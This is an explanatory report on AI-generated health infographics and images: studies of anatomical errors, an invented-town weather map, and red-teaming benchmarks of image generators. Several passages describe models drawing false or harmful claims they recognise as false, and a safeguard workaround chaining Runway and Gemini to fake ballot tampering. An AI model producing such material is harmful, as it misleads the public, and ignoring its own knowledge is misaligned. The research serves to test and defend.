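People who make charts with a chatbot often miss the flaws in them. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes interviews with people who had little experience of data graphics and had used ChatGPT to make some. Eight of them linked their trust in ChatGPT to how clear its charts looked, even when the charts had design flaws they hadn't recognised. One participant reported high trust and found the charts easy to understand, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each.

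The participants rarely checked the charts and tended to react only after something seemed wrong. But the interviews did not compare charts with written answers, so the same people might have trusted a well-organised paragraph just as much.

### What pictures add to understanding

The main argument for visual advice is that pictures can help people understand and remember it. Whitehead, Davis and colleagues (2025) summarize earlier research in *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words* and report that pictures generally have a small positive effect on how well people understand a text. People also remember pictures better than words. Michael and colleagues mention that pictures help people understand how a bicycle pump works. Dressing a burn is likewise a sequence of physical actions, and a drawing can show more easily than a sentence how far a bandage should extend.

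The best format for numbers depends on how the reader will use them. According to Dragicevic and Jansen, researchers now broadly agree that charts are better for estimates and comparisons, and tables for looking up exact values. A medicine dose is an exact value, so an illustrated page should still print it as a number.

Pictures may be especially useful for health risks, because percentages are easy to misunderstand. If the risk of catching a cold falls from 83 to 63 percent, that is a drop of 20 percentage points but also a 24 percent reduction. It is clearer to say that of every 20 people who would have caught a cold, about 15 still will. Health communicators often draw this as an icon array, a set of small figures with some coloured in.

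Dragicevic and Jansen discovered the value of icon arrays almost by accident. In their second experiment, many participants seemed to have entered the number of people who would stay well instead of the number who would fall ill. When they replaced the answer box with a slider that coloured in figures on an icon array, those reversed answers almost disappeared. But an icon array only helps if the right number of figures is coloured. Image generators can miscount, so it is safer to draw one with code.

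Pictures may also help people learn from corrections, but the evidence conflicts. In the experiment by Pulm and colleagues, people who got feedback with photographs became better at telling true statements from false ones. Whitehead and colleagues found no such benefit in six experiments. In one of them, 227 people read corrections of common scientific misconceptions, such as the idea that encephalitis is an inflammation of the liver. Some corrections included a picture of the misconception (for example, a liver), with or without a red X.

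Later experiments also used pictures of the right answer, longer delays, and false claims about COVID-19. Written corrections worked well throughout, and adding pictures didn't change their effectiveness. If the same holds for burns, adding a picture of crossed-out butter to a chatbot's correction of the butter myth would help little, but it wouldn't reinforce the myth.

### Experiments with AI-made pictures

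Apart from the interviews about ChatGPT's charts, all the findings above are based on human-made images. Applying them to generated infographics assumes that people respond to both the same way. Later sections cover how people rate harmful images compared with text versions, and whether AI labels change belief.

The closest experiment with generated images concerns false news. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) wrote 20 false headlines to match photograph-like images made with Midjourney. They mixed these with 20 true headlines and real photographs. A group of 212 people in the United States rated how realistic each image looked and how much evidence it gave for its headline, then rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10.

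For false headlines, each extra point people gave the picture for realism went with 0.36 points more belief in the headline, and each extra point for evidence with 0.29. But every headline had a picture, so the experiment can't show whether people would have believed the words less on their own. The same people also rated both the pictures and the headlines, and someone who finds an event plausible may rate both more generously.

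The researchers avoided health topics, and an infographic isn't usually meant to look like a photograph. For a burn guide, the equivalent of realism might be how closely it resembles a clinic's leaflet.

Looking carefully at the pictures seemed to make people slightly less likely to believe false headlines. Their average belief was 4.14, against 4.41 in a separate group of 150 people who judged the headlines without first rating the images. The two groups believed the true headlines about equally. Telling people plainly that a headline was false had a much larger effect, cutting average belief from 4.14 to 2.13, and it worked about as well for realistic images as for unrealistic ones.

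*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) reports the reverse comparison, in which researchers added words to pictures. Participants saw graphics about how an AI system makes decisions, either alone or with explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised people's trust by 0.39 standard deviations and their sense of understanding by 0.47. People can feel they understand a graphic better even when the explanation is wrong. Captions may therefore increase people's trust in an infographic as much as the drawings do.

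## What has gone wrong when generated pictures were used as guidance?

People have used generated pictures to teach medicine, present a weather forecast and illustrate journal articles, and experts have found serious errors in all three. There is much less evidence that these errors hurt anyone. One man was hospitalized after following ChatGPT's health advice, but that advice came as text.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

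As of March 2026, about a third of American adults had used AI for health information or advice, according to a survey cited by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*. Among these users, 65 percent said a major reason was wanting a quick answer, and 36 percent felt more comfortable looking up health questions in private. More than 40 million people use ChatGPT for this purpose, according to an OpenAI figure that Riddle (2026) cites in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. These figures don't measure how many people wanted a picture.

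Health workers also use chatbots to make pictures. In an October 2026 survey, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Educational Material for Critical Care*, 63 respondents had used AI to make "One Minute Wonders", short teaching sheets for colleagues. Of these, 41 had used it for figures. Almost all used ChatGPT, and 37 used a free version of their AI tool. They typically rated their skill at the task as 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Free ChatGPT accounts don't get the image mode that searches and reasons before drawing, so some of these sheets may have been made with the weaker mode.

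Other people see AI-made health content without asking for it. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook accounts that share such content in English and Spanish. Together they had more than 81.5 million followers, though someone who follows several of the accounts may be counted more than once, and following an account doesn't mean believing it.

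### Wrong labels and wrong anatomy

Sharma, Singh and Mahgoub (2026) distinguish label errors in medical drawings, where a label names the wrong structure, from anatomical errors, where a structure is missing, misplaced or invented. Their review, *Terminologia Anatomica Compliance in Generative Artificial Intelligence Outputs*, examines how well AI systems follow the standard international names for body parts. On a drawing of a burnt hand, the word "tendon" beside a nerve would be a label error, while a nerve that no human hand contains would be an anatomical error, even if its label were spelled correctly.

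Older image generators often got both the anatomy and the text wrong. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which 33 health professionals rated 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts made by DALL·E 3, which ChatGPT used at the time. The raters judged 80.8 percent of the pictures anatomically wrong or invented, and 85.2 percent had incorrect text.

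Both problems were still severe in a much larger test from October 2025. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) asked six generators for labelled, anatomically accurate pictures to explain hand operations to patients. They requested 50 pictures per generator for each of five conditions, or 1,500 in all. A hand surgery fellow, a surgical resident and a medical student scored every picture from 0 to 2 on several criteria. The table shows the average scores of the three generators with the most legible labels.

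| Generator | Clear and detailed | Legible labels | Correct anatomy | Right surgical site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Gemini | 1.99 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 1.99 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The pictures were almost perfectly sharp, but a patient could have learned little from them. Every generator averaged below 1 for labels, the score given when only some labels were legible. A picture scored 0 for surgical site if it left the site out, for example by showing the back of the hand for carpal tunnel surgery, which is done from the palm side.

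The reviewers found invented anatomy in 1,497 of the 1,500 pictures. The errors ranged from a small extra blood vessel in a recognisable hand to pictures that no longer resembled a hand. DALL-E averaged 0.96 on this criterion, close to the score for invented structures that don't distract from the picture. An extra vessel probably wouldn't confuse a patient about where the cut will be, but it could mislead a trainee surgeon.

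The label score covers only spelling and lettering, so a correctly spelled label on the wrong tendon could still earn full marks. The article gives no version numbers for the generators, so its results are hard to apply to current products. Duggan and colleagues also compared the pictures with an assumed perfect score instead of having the reviewers grade human drawings. That assumption is probably close to the truth. In two 2024 studies of eye surgery pictures that Wang and colleagues summarise, human-made illustrations scored 97.1 and 95.6 percent, and AI-made ones scored between 29 and 39 percent.

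Some researchers check each structure in a picture separately. Sharma and colleagues describe a test of 144 images from six generators. DALL-E did best, but only 37.4 percent of the structures in its images were both present and correct. Another study in their review mapped thousands of items in Midjourney pictures to the standard list of body parts. More detailed prompts raised the share of structures that appeared from 21.7 to 40.3 percent, and the share in a proper arrangement from 4.6 to 15.5 percent, so a better prompt can improve a picture and still leave most of it wrong.

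AI systems also often misname anatomical structures. In *Comparative Morphometric and Structural Analysis of the Ovine Brain*, a May 2026 study of sheep brains, ChatGPT misidentified 33 of 41 structures, and Artlist, another AI tool, misidentified 50 of 70. Sheep anatomy is probably rarer than human anatomy in training data, so error rates for human brains may be lower.

Newer generators can draw injuries more convincingly. *Dall-E in hand surgery*, published in May 2025, compared how three generations of OpenAI's technology drew a dislocated thumb. DALL-E 2 produced distorted panels with spelling errors, and DALL-E 3 drew inaccurate bones with no clear dislocation. GPT-4o produced a realistic swollen, bruised thumb bent at an unnatural angle. This is only one example, and GPT-4o's picture was easier to draw accurately in one respect, because it showed skin and no bones or nerves.

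### Scans, eyes and skin

Generated scans did badly in a July 2026 study. In *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trainee could use a chatbot to produce examples of rare emergencies in children. They chose ten diagnostic errors that radiologists particularly fear and divided them into 22 scenarios, such as a skull fracture or swelling of the brain. Between August and November 2025, GPT-5 (through Microsoft Copilot) and Gemini 3 Pro (which draws with Nano Banana Pro) each made five images per scenario.

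Eight paediatric radiologists then examined all 220 images without knowing which system had made them. Only 19 images, or 8.6 percent, were considered suitable for teaching by more than half of the radiologists. GPT-5 made 14 of these and Gemini made five.

The article gives two p-values for that difference, 0.031 in the abstract and 0.052 in the main text. Fisher's exact test, the method the researchers describe, gives 0.052, which is just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, so chance could explain the gap. GPT-5's lead is clearer under a stricter standard. Seven of its images were accepted by at least seven of the eight radiologists, and none of Gemini's were.

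Many of the errors were anatomical. Gemini repeatedly drew rib-like bones around the brain, and in one scan the two halves of the brain looked like a pair of kidneys. GPT-5 put extra lobes inside the brain's fluid-filled spaces in one image. Gemini got the type of scan right in all five images for only 2 of the 22 scenarios. Nano Banana Pro had led most of the infographic tests, but its strength with charts and diagrams didn't carry over to scans.

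GPT-5 did well on a few subjects. All eight radiologists accepted one of its three-dimensional images of a skull fracture, and seven accepted each of three scans showing bleeding between the skull and the brain. Reith and colleagues warn that the inaccurate images could impair learning, but the study didn't measure that harm because no trainees took part.

Some pictures of the outside of the eye were much better. In *Assessing the quality and educational applicability of AI-generated anterior segment images* (November 2025), 20 ophthalmologists scored generated images of eye conditions. Wang and colleagues' table of studies lists the generator as OpenAI's Sora Turbo. Five images reached the maximum score of 25, including those of a cataract, a drooping eyelid and a healthy eye. The two worst showed an eyelid turned inward (12.5) and a foreign body stuck in the cornea. Someone with a metal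 splinter in the eye might well ask a chatbot on the spot, whereas a cataract develops slowly enough to leave time for seeing a doctor.

In the newest test, reported in *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care*, Kulinski, Lim and Rozen (2026) asked four chatbots in late August 2026 for pictures of the three main types of skin cancer. Two plastic surgeons rated the pictures from 1 to 5. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Luna, scored between 3 and 5 for accuracy, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 2 every time. With three image prompts and two raters, the study is too small to give an error rate for either product.

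Claude and Copilot declined, both citing the risk of misleading people or encouraging self-diagnosis. Claude doesn't generate photographs, so its refusal may not reflect a policy specific to skin cancer.

Every picture in the study showed white skin. Kulinski and colleagues note that skin cancer is less common in people of colour but tends to have worse outcomes, partly because doctors diagnose it late. An accurate picture of a melanoma on white skin can still lead a person with dark skin to think that their own mole looks nothing like it. An expert who rates pictures one at a time could easily miss this problem, because it only shows when the whole set is checked for dark skin.

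None of these studies covers exercise guides or burns. The closest first-aid evidence is an early feasibility study included in the review *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*. The study found DALL·E 3's drawings of CPR clear and usable, but the model's heart traces were invalid for teaching because they lacked a standard part of the wave. A generator may therefore draw a familiar action well but fail at a line whose exact shape matters.

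### Finding the errors before someone uses the picture

One expert's approval is a weak safeguard. In the study by Reith and colleagues, 59 of GPT-5's 110 images were acceptable to at least one radiologist, but only 14 were acceptable to a majority. A hospital that asked a single radiologist to approve teaching pictures would probably accept some that most of its radiologists would reject.

A chatbot may be even worse at checking these pictures. In one of the eye surgery studies, ChatGPT-4o rated AI-made illustrations substantially more favourably than human reviewers. In a study included in the review by Sharma and colleagues, it correctly named only 59 of 265 structures marked on photographs of cadavers, even with three attempts at each. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to show that before relying on one to approve anatomical drawings.

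Radiologists can't count on a generated X-ray looking fake. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which radiologists who didn't know the study's purpose ranked the technical quality of X-rays made by ChatGPT. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41 percent identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that some X-rays were synthetic, they told real from generated with an average accuracy of 75 percent. Four AI models scored between 57 and 85 percent.

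The radiologists were asked to spot fakes, so the results don't show whether they would notice a wrong bone. But a doctor who mistakes a generated X-ray for a real one has little reason to question its anatomy.

### A wind forecast for towns that don't exist

On January 3, 2026, the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie in neighbouring Idaho. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10 percent chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, escaping the stronger gusts. Neither town exists. The map also got several other names and some of the geography wrong, according to *‘Whata Bod’*, a Washington Post report by Mellen. The date comes from *Incident 1332* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

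The agency confirmed that a local office had used generative AI to make a base map, the background on which forecasters display their information. Its spokeswoman, Erica Grow Cei, said the map had "inadvertently displayed illegible city names" and that staff had quickly corrected it. "Illegible" doesn't describe the problem well, because "Whata Bod" was readable but isn't a real place.

The office left the post up until Monday and deleted it the same day the Washington Post contacted officials about it. The replacement had fewer errors but still looked AI-generated, according to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*.

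The Weather Service's office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had already posted a wind forecast on November 25, 2025, with misspelled place names and the Google Gemini logo in the corner. The agency did not confirm that AI had made the image, but the logo is strong evidence that it had. The image was still online when Gizmodo wrote about the Idaho map in January.

Gizmodo's headline refers to AI-generated weather predictions, but the agency confirmed only that AI had made the base map. The 10 percent could have been a sound estimate, but residents use place names to find the forecast for their own area. Someone on Camas Prairie who couldn't find their town would have to guess which number applied to them. Because the geography was also wrong, the number nearest their home on the map might have been for somewhere else.

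The official account made the background look as reliable as the forecast. Followers of the Weather Service have good reason to trust its meteorologists on wind, and no obvious reason to suspect that nobody had checked the towns. The experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues are consistent with this, since students believed statements more when a credible source accompanied them. Local residents were best placed to notice the error, while a driver passing through might have assumed that Whata Bod was a small place.

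It is less clear why the office missed the errors. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Post that people without training in checking for invented details won't realise they are making a mistake. John Sokich, who worked at the agency for 45 years, said its policy was to label experimental products, and he attributed the missing label to an oversight. Hundreds of employees had left the Weather Service in the previous year, which may have reduced the time available for checking, but neither report shows that it did. The agency hasn't named the tool used to make the Idaho map. Gizmodo presumes it was Gemini, which federal agencies have been able to use under an agreement from August 2025.

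Neither article identifies anyone who made a bad decision because of the map, and the forecast was mild. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, worried about public trust in the Weather Service but doubted that it would use generative AI for dangerous weather. However, the agency told reporters that using AI for public material is uncommon but not prohibited. A map of a wildfire or blizzard with the same errors could send people the wrong way.

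### Generated figures in scientific journals

Readers also rely on scientific journals to check the pictures they publish. Sharma and colleagues describe a search of 4,734 manuscripts in selected journals that found 37 articles with drawings of facial anatomy. Four of those articles, all from 2025, contained 12 AI-generated figures between them, and all 12 had gross anatomical errors.

Four articles are too few to show how common such figures are, and the search covered only faces. But in all four, everyone responsible for checking the manuscript missed the errors or let them through. An invented nerve in a drawing of the face could mislead a clinician who operates or gives injections there. The review doesn't link any of the figures to a patient, so here too the harm is possible but not documented.

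An earlier case was easier to spot, even without training. A peer-reviewed journal published a generated figure of a rat with absurd genitals, which Popular Science covered in *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates faulty images in research papers, warned at the time that more realistic generated figures had "likely already infiltrated the scientific literature". The facial drawings from 2025 are consistent with her warning, because it takes an anatomist to see that a plausible-looking muscle attaches to the wrong bone.

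### Harm that leaves no record

The documented cases of harm involve text. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. Following its advice, he replaced table salt, which is sodium chloride, with sodium bromide. Bromide poisoning later put him in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to explain. They couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never knew exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

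In a milder case, ChatGPT gave a couple the wrong operating hours for a ropeway on Mount Misen in Japan, which left them stranded after a hike, according to a September 2025 report listed in the AI Incident Database. Checking the operator's own timetable would probably have prevented this. The couple had relied on a written answer, but a generated map or timetable with the same error could have had the same result.

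The lack of similar cases involving pictures is only weak evidence that pictures are safer, because far more people have asked chatbots for text, and for longer. DeVerna and colleagues also argue that harm from AI health advice is mostly invisible. A doctor's advice goes into a medical record and a dangerous drug leads to official reports, but normally only the user and the company can see an exchange with a chatbot. A person whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation.

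A picture can leave slightly more evidence than a chat, because people save and forward pictures. If a burn guide listed two minutes of cooling instead of twenty, a doctor could look at it on the patient's phone. But the file wouldn't include the request behind it, and the patient might not know that a chatbot had made it. The patient would also need a reason to mention the guide and may have none, because a burn that heals badly after too little cooling looks much like one that was severe to begin with.

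People noticed the Weather Service error because the map was public and anyone could look up the towns. A burn guide that a chatbot draws for one person may never reach anyone who could spot a mistake.

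## Will a model draw false claims or dangerous instructions?

The mistakes described so far came mostly from requests for accurate pictures, but users can also ask for pictures of things that are untrue. In late 2025, Chomnalez and Rubinson tested Nano Banana Pro, one of the leading image generators, for NewsGuard, the company that later audited voice assistants. They asked the model to illustrate 30 false claims, and it drew all 30 at the first attempt (*Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, 2025).

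The claims had spread online in October and November 2025. They covered health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, global brands and Russian influence operations, with five claims on each topic. Each prompt was a short description based on the wording of the claim. The results included a graph falsely showing that measles infections protect people against cancer, and a fake CNN broadcast announcing that a study had proved vaccines cause autism.

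Three of the pictures contained convincing details that nobody had requested. One prompt mentioned a post by the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel without naming her, and Nano Banana Pro put her real name in an invented account handle. The same tendency to fill gaps with real-world facts is useful in an honest infographic.

If the model had a one-in-ten chance of failing each request, it would have had only a 4 percent chance of completing all 30, so its true success rate for requests like these was probably above 90 percent. But the analysts chose claims that suited pictures, and they judged the results themselves.

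Google's general policy on AI use forbids misleading claims about harmful health practices when the aim is to deceive, but it doesn't specify a penalty. When the analysts asked Gemini about Nano Banana Pro's safeguards, it described guardrails against "demonstrably false or misleading information". A chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence that they work. Google asked to see the pictures and then did not comment on them.

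In NewsGuard's voice audit, published in February 2026, Gemini Live fulfilled about half of the requests for a false script. The two audits used different claims and products, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Google's safeguards were weaker for pictures than for speech.

### Election falsehoods in words and pictures

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a study that the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, ran from February to August 2026. The researchers gave six chatbots false election claims in writing, and all six consistently declined to endorse them. But every tool the researchers asked for fake images, video or audio produced something convincing. The fakes included a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

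The written test checked whether a chatbot would agree with a claim, while the visual test checked whether a tool would make something on request, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pictures. To do that, the researchers would also have had to ask for the text of a fake memo. Ahmed gives no success rates.

Some tools changed a request instead of refusing it. When the researchers asked the generator Runway for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail. They then gave that picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, and it did. Safeguards also varied within a single product. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" mark and wouldn't remove it, but the faster version removed the mark when asked.

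*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center repeated its tests on six image generators in October 2026 and found real safety improvements at only one company, apparently OpenAI. ChatGPT now answered election fraud prompts with cartoons, and its slower version refused to produce the memo. Meta AI had become more permissive and produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

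*Fake Image Factories*, a 2024 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found that four popular tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of cases. The test used its own prompts and standards, so comparing it with the later results doesn't establish whether generators in general have become more likely to draw election falsehoods.

### Recognising a claim as false and drawing it anyway

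A model might draw a false claim because it lacks the facts, or despite having them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *False Claims, Credible Images*. Their benchmark, EpiReal-Bench, which appeared in October 2026, contains 1,000 false claims, 100 in each of ten subject areas, including health, elections, science and the economy. A language model and the researchers proposed the claims, and five people checked that each was specific, plausible and definitely false. The researchers left out fiction and unresolved controversies.

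They then combined every claim with ten formats that people tend to trust, such as a newspaper page, a phone alert, an official document, a textbook page and a documentary photograph. This produced 10,000 prompts for four commercial image models. GPT-5.4 scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how convincingly it presented the claim as true, and only a 5 counted as a success.

In a separate test, the researchers asked each model whether the claims were reliable. Nano Banana 2 answered in text. The other three had to draw their verdicts, and GPT-5.4 interpreted the pictures. The researchers also included true claims to check whether a model was simply calling everything false.

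| Model | False claims recognised | True claims recognised | False claims drawn as credible evidence | Health claims drawn | Textbook pages | Documentary photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 100% | 98% | 77% | 84% | 75% | 24% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 99% | 56% | 69% | 33% | 18% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58% | 95% | 89% | 88% | 90% | 75% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 46% | 93% | 73% | 71% | 63% | 23% |

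When asked, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every false claim as false, but they still drew 77 and 56 percent of them, respectively, as credible evidence. Ye and colleagues call this the verification-generation gap. It is especially clear in GPT Image 2 because the model gave its verdicts as pictures. It could draw a page labelling a claim false and, for a different prompt, a textbook page presenting the same claim as fact.

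This gap also affects honest users. Someone who asks whether butter helps a burn will probably get a correct answer. But someone who already believes it does might just ask for a poster recommending it, and the model may draw one without correcting them.

Grok and Seedream also failed to recognise many claims as false, though some of these failures may have been verdicts of "uncertain", which the researchers didn't count as recognition. Better knowledge or a web search might help with the claims they missed, but neither would help a model that already has the right answer and doesn't use it.

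Ye and colleagues measure the gap as the share of false claims a model recognises minus the share it draws. The result is positive for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 and negative for the other two models. This measure is misleading because a model that recognised every falsehood and drew them all would score zero, as if it had no gap.

The number of claims a model both recognised as false and drew is more informative. Out of every 100 false claims, Grok failed to recognise about 42 and drew about 89. Even if it drew all 42 that it failed to recognise, at least 47 of the pictures showed claims it had identified as false. The same calculation gives at least 19 in 100 for Seedream. If both tests covered the same claims, all four models draw claims they can recognise as false, and Grok and Seedream also often fail to recognise false claims.

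### How solid the EpiReal-Bench rates are

Stricter safeguards probably aren't the only reason for the low rates for documentary photographs, though Ye and colleagues interpret the rates that way. A newspaper page can print the whole claim as a headline, but a photograph has to convey it mostly through the scene. GPT Image 2's photographs averaged 3.99 out of 5, which suggests many conveyed much of the claim but missed the top score. The results don't separate these near misses from refusals, so Nano Banana 2's 56 percent doesn't mean it refused the other 44 percent.

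The number of images also seems to vary between models. Nano Banana 2's results for the ten formats each match a whole number of successes out of 79 or 80, and 446 successes out of 799 gives its published total of 55.82 percent. This suggests it was tested on about 800 images instead of 10,000. The sampling error would be only three or four percentage points, too small to change the main finding.

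A bigger uncertainty is that the 77 percent depends on how GPT-5.4, the judge, distinguishes a 4 from a 5, and the researchers report no human check of those scores. They did ask 20 people to rate how credible a sample of 1,000 pictures looked, and people and models broadly agreed on which formats looked most credible. The participants didn't have to decide whether they believed a claim, so the test doesn't show how many people the pictures would fool.

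GPT Image 2 drew 84 percent of false health claims, its worst result for any subject. ChatGPT 4o had looked more cautious in an earlier test with 50 public health prompts, which Chu, Modi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images*. It combined good pictures with strong protection against misleading content, while several other applications readily made images that, for example, promoted tanning beds as healthy or played down the risks of drinking during pregnancy. Chu and colleagues concluded that the obstacle to safeguards was developers' priorities, not the technology.

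The two tests used different requests and generations of the model, which could explain the difference. Ye and colleagues also probably used the API, since they cite OpenAI's developer documentation, and the API may lack some of ChatGPT's checks. If so, a company that builds the same image model into its own health app may not get ChatGPT's level of protection.

### Pictures that help someone do harm

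Pictures can be dangerous in ways other than making false claims. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced the term functional visual harm in *FVH-Bench*, another benchmark from October 2026. The term covers pictures like the poster recommending butter for burns. One of their examples is a hospital-style handout with a decision tree that directs people with serious symptoms to stay at home. A patient who followed it could die, even though it contains no blood, weapons or nudity.

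The benchmark classifies requests by what the picture would be used for:

- showing how to carry out a harmful action
- serving as false evidence, such as a forged record or credential
- simulating a website, app or conversation in order to deceive
- lending a harmful claim the authority of an institution or expert
- making something harmful attractive or persuasive

The requests also cover ten areas of risk, including physical hazards, fraud, hate and sexual exploitation. Medical and health misguidance is the largest. GPT-5.4 drafted 750 candidate requests in a multi-stage process. Five people reviewed each candidate that got through, and at least four had to agree that it had a clear harmful objective and fitted its categories, which left 669 requests.

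The researchers sent all the requests to 11 image generators. Three AI models then scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how closely it matched the request, how fully it contained the intended harmful content, and how usable it was for the harmful purpose.

| Generator | Refused | Match to request | Harmful content | Usability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.4% | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 |
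| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.6% | 4.55 | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.0% | 4.33 | 4.59 | 3.84 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.8% | 4.39 | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| Nano Banana | 2.7% | 4.01 | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.5% | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.5% | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.9% | 4.06 | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.0% | 4.57 | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.9% | 3.79 | 3.83 | 3.53 |
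| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.4% | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

The average refusal rate was 2.45 percent. GPT Image 2 refused most often, but it still refused only 36 of the 669 requests, and the pictures it did make scored highest for harmful content and usability.

Human ratings support these scores better than they support those in EpiReal-Bench. Three people rated each of 300 pictures, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with the models' scores and differed from them by 0.20 to 0.35 points on average. Small differences between scores still don't mean much. The average scores for harmful content range from 4.50 to 4.63 across the five uses, yet the overall average is 4.46, which is hard to explain because it is lower than all five.

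### Better drawing makes a harmful picture more usable

Generators that followed the requests more closely also made more harmful pictures. Across the 11 models, match to the request had a rank correlation of 0.96 with harmful content and a correlation of 0.95 with usability.

The benchmark's design partly explains this link, because every request asks for something harmful, so a picture that closely matches its request will nearly always contain the harm. The same AI judges also scored all three measures. The 11 generators come from only five companies, so they are not 11 independent cases. Refusals were too rare among these models to weaken the link, but developers could train a generator that draws well to refuse, so the correlations don't show that better general drawing skills must make a generator more dangerous.

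Zhu and colleagues also compared individual pictures, after adjusting for differences between generators and between requests. Harmful content correlated most strongly with accurate text and data (0.44), and usability correlated most strongly with structure and layout (0.43). Garbled captions and misplaced arrows spoil honest infographics, but they had apparently been limiting harmful ones too. When developers fix those errors to give people better burn guides, they also remove this unintended limit on harmful infographics.

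### The same material as plain text

Zhu and colleagues compared pictures with writing using 100 pairs, 20 for each of the five uses. Each pair consisted of a generated picture and a plain-text version of the same request, without the instructions on layout and style. Five trained raters scored how well each picture or text would support the harmful purpose. They saw the two halves of a pair a week apart, which made it harder to compare them from memory.

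Pictures received higher average ratings for all five uses. The gap was largest for false evidence and simulated interfaces, where it is least surprising, since a forged certificate is of little use as a paragraph of text. The gap was smaller for showing how to carry out an action, which is the more relevant category for advice.

The researchers also wrote the text versions from the requests, not from the finished pictures. An image generator may add details, as Nano Banana Pro did for NewsGuard, so some pictures may have contained more information than their text versions. The raters knew the harmful purpose and judged how well the material would serve it, so their ratings don't show that an ordinary reader would believe or follow a picture more readily than the same words.

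### Can a filter recognise these pictures?

A developer can also screen pictures after the model draws them. Zhu and colleagues tested five existing safety detectors on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of similar kinds. The share of harmful pictures caught ranged from 1.6 percent for LlavaGuard to 44 percent for Shieldstral. Google's ShieldGemma 2 caught 5.6 percent. Anyone building an image service might use these detectors, but the results don't measure the developers' own filters, which the next section covers.

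Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6 percent of the harmful pictures when given only the pictures, and 43 percent when also given the prompts. The prompts evidently contained signs of harm that the detector missed in the pictures. Someone who checks a picture after it has left the chat, such as a social media moderator, usually can't see the prompt.

General-purpose models did better when given a written safety policy covering all ten risk areas. The open model Qwen3-VL caught 49.8 percent and GPT-5.4 62.6 percent. The researchers then had both models check each of the five harmful uses separately. For each use, the detector called a picture unsafe only if it met three conditions and had no valid excuse.

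A poster recommending butter for burns under a hospital's name would go through the check on false authority like this:

1. Does the picture invoke an institution or expert? It names a hospital.
2. Is the claim or recommendation misleading or dangerous? Butter is bad advice for a burn.
3. Does the institution lend credibility to the claim? The poster presents the remedy as the hospital's own advice.
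4. Does the picture clearly refute, mock or criticise the claim? If not, the detector marks it unsafe.

With this method, recall rose to 80.4 percent for Qwen3-VL and 90.8 percent for GPT-5.4. Part of the improvement may come from repeated checking, because a picture that passes the first check gets up to two more. The method averaged 1.57 model calls per picture, compared with one for the general policy. The researchers also designed it around the same five uses on which they based the requests, so it could do worse on harmful pictures that don't fit those uses.

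Neither version raised a false alarm on the 200 harmless pictures, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. At that rate, OpenAI would wrongly block 60 million images a week if it screened all 4 billion of its weekly images. The harmless pictures were also fairly easy cases, such as ordinary guides, notices and forms. A fairer test would include a first-aid teacher's poster that shows butter on a burn to warn against it.

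### From a test request to actual harm

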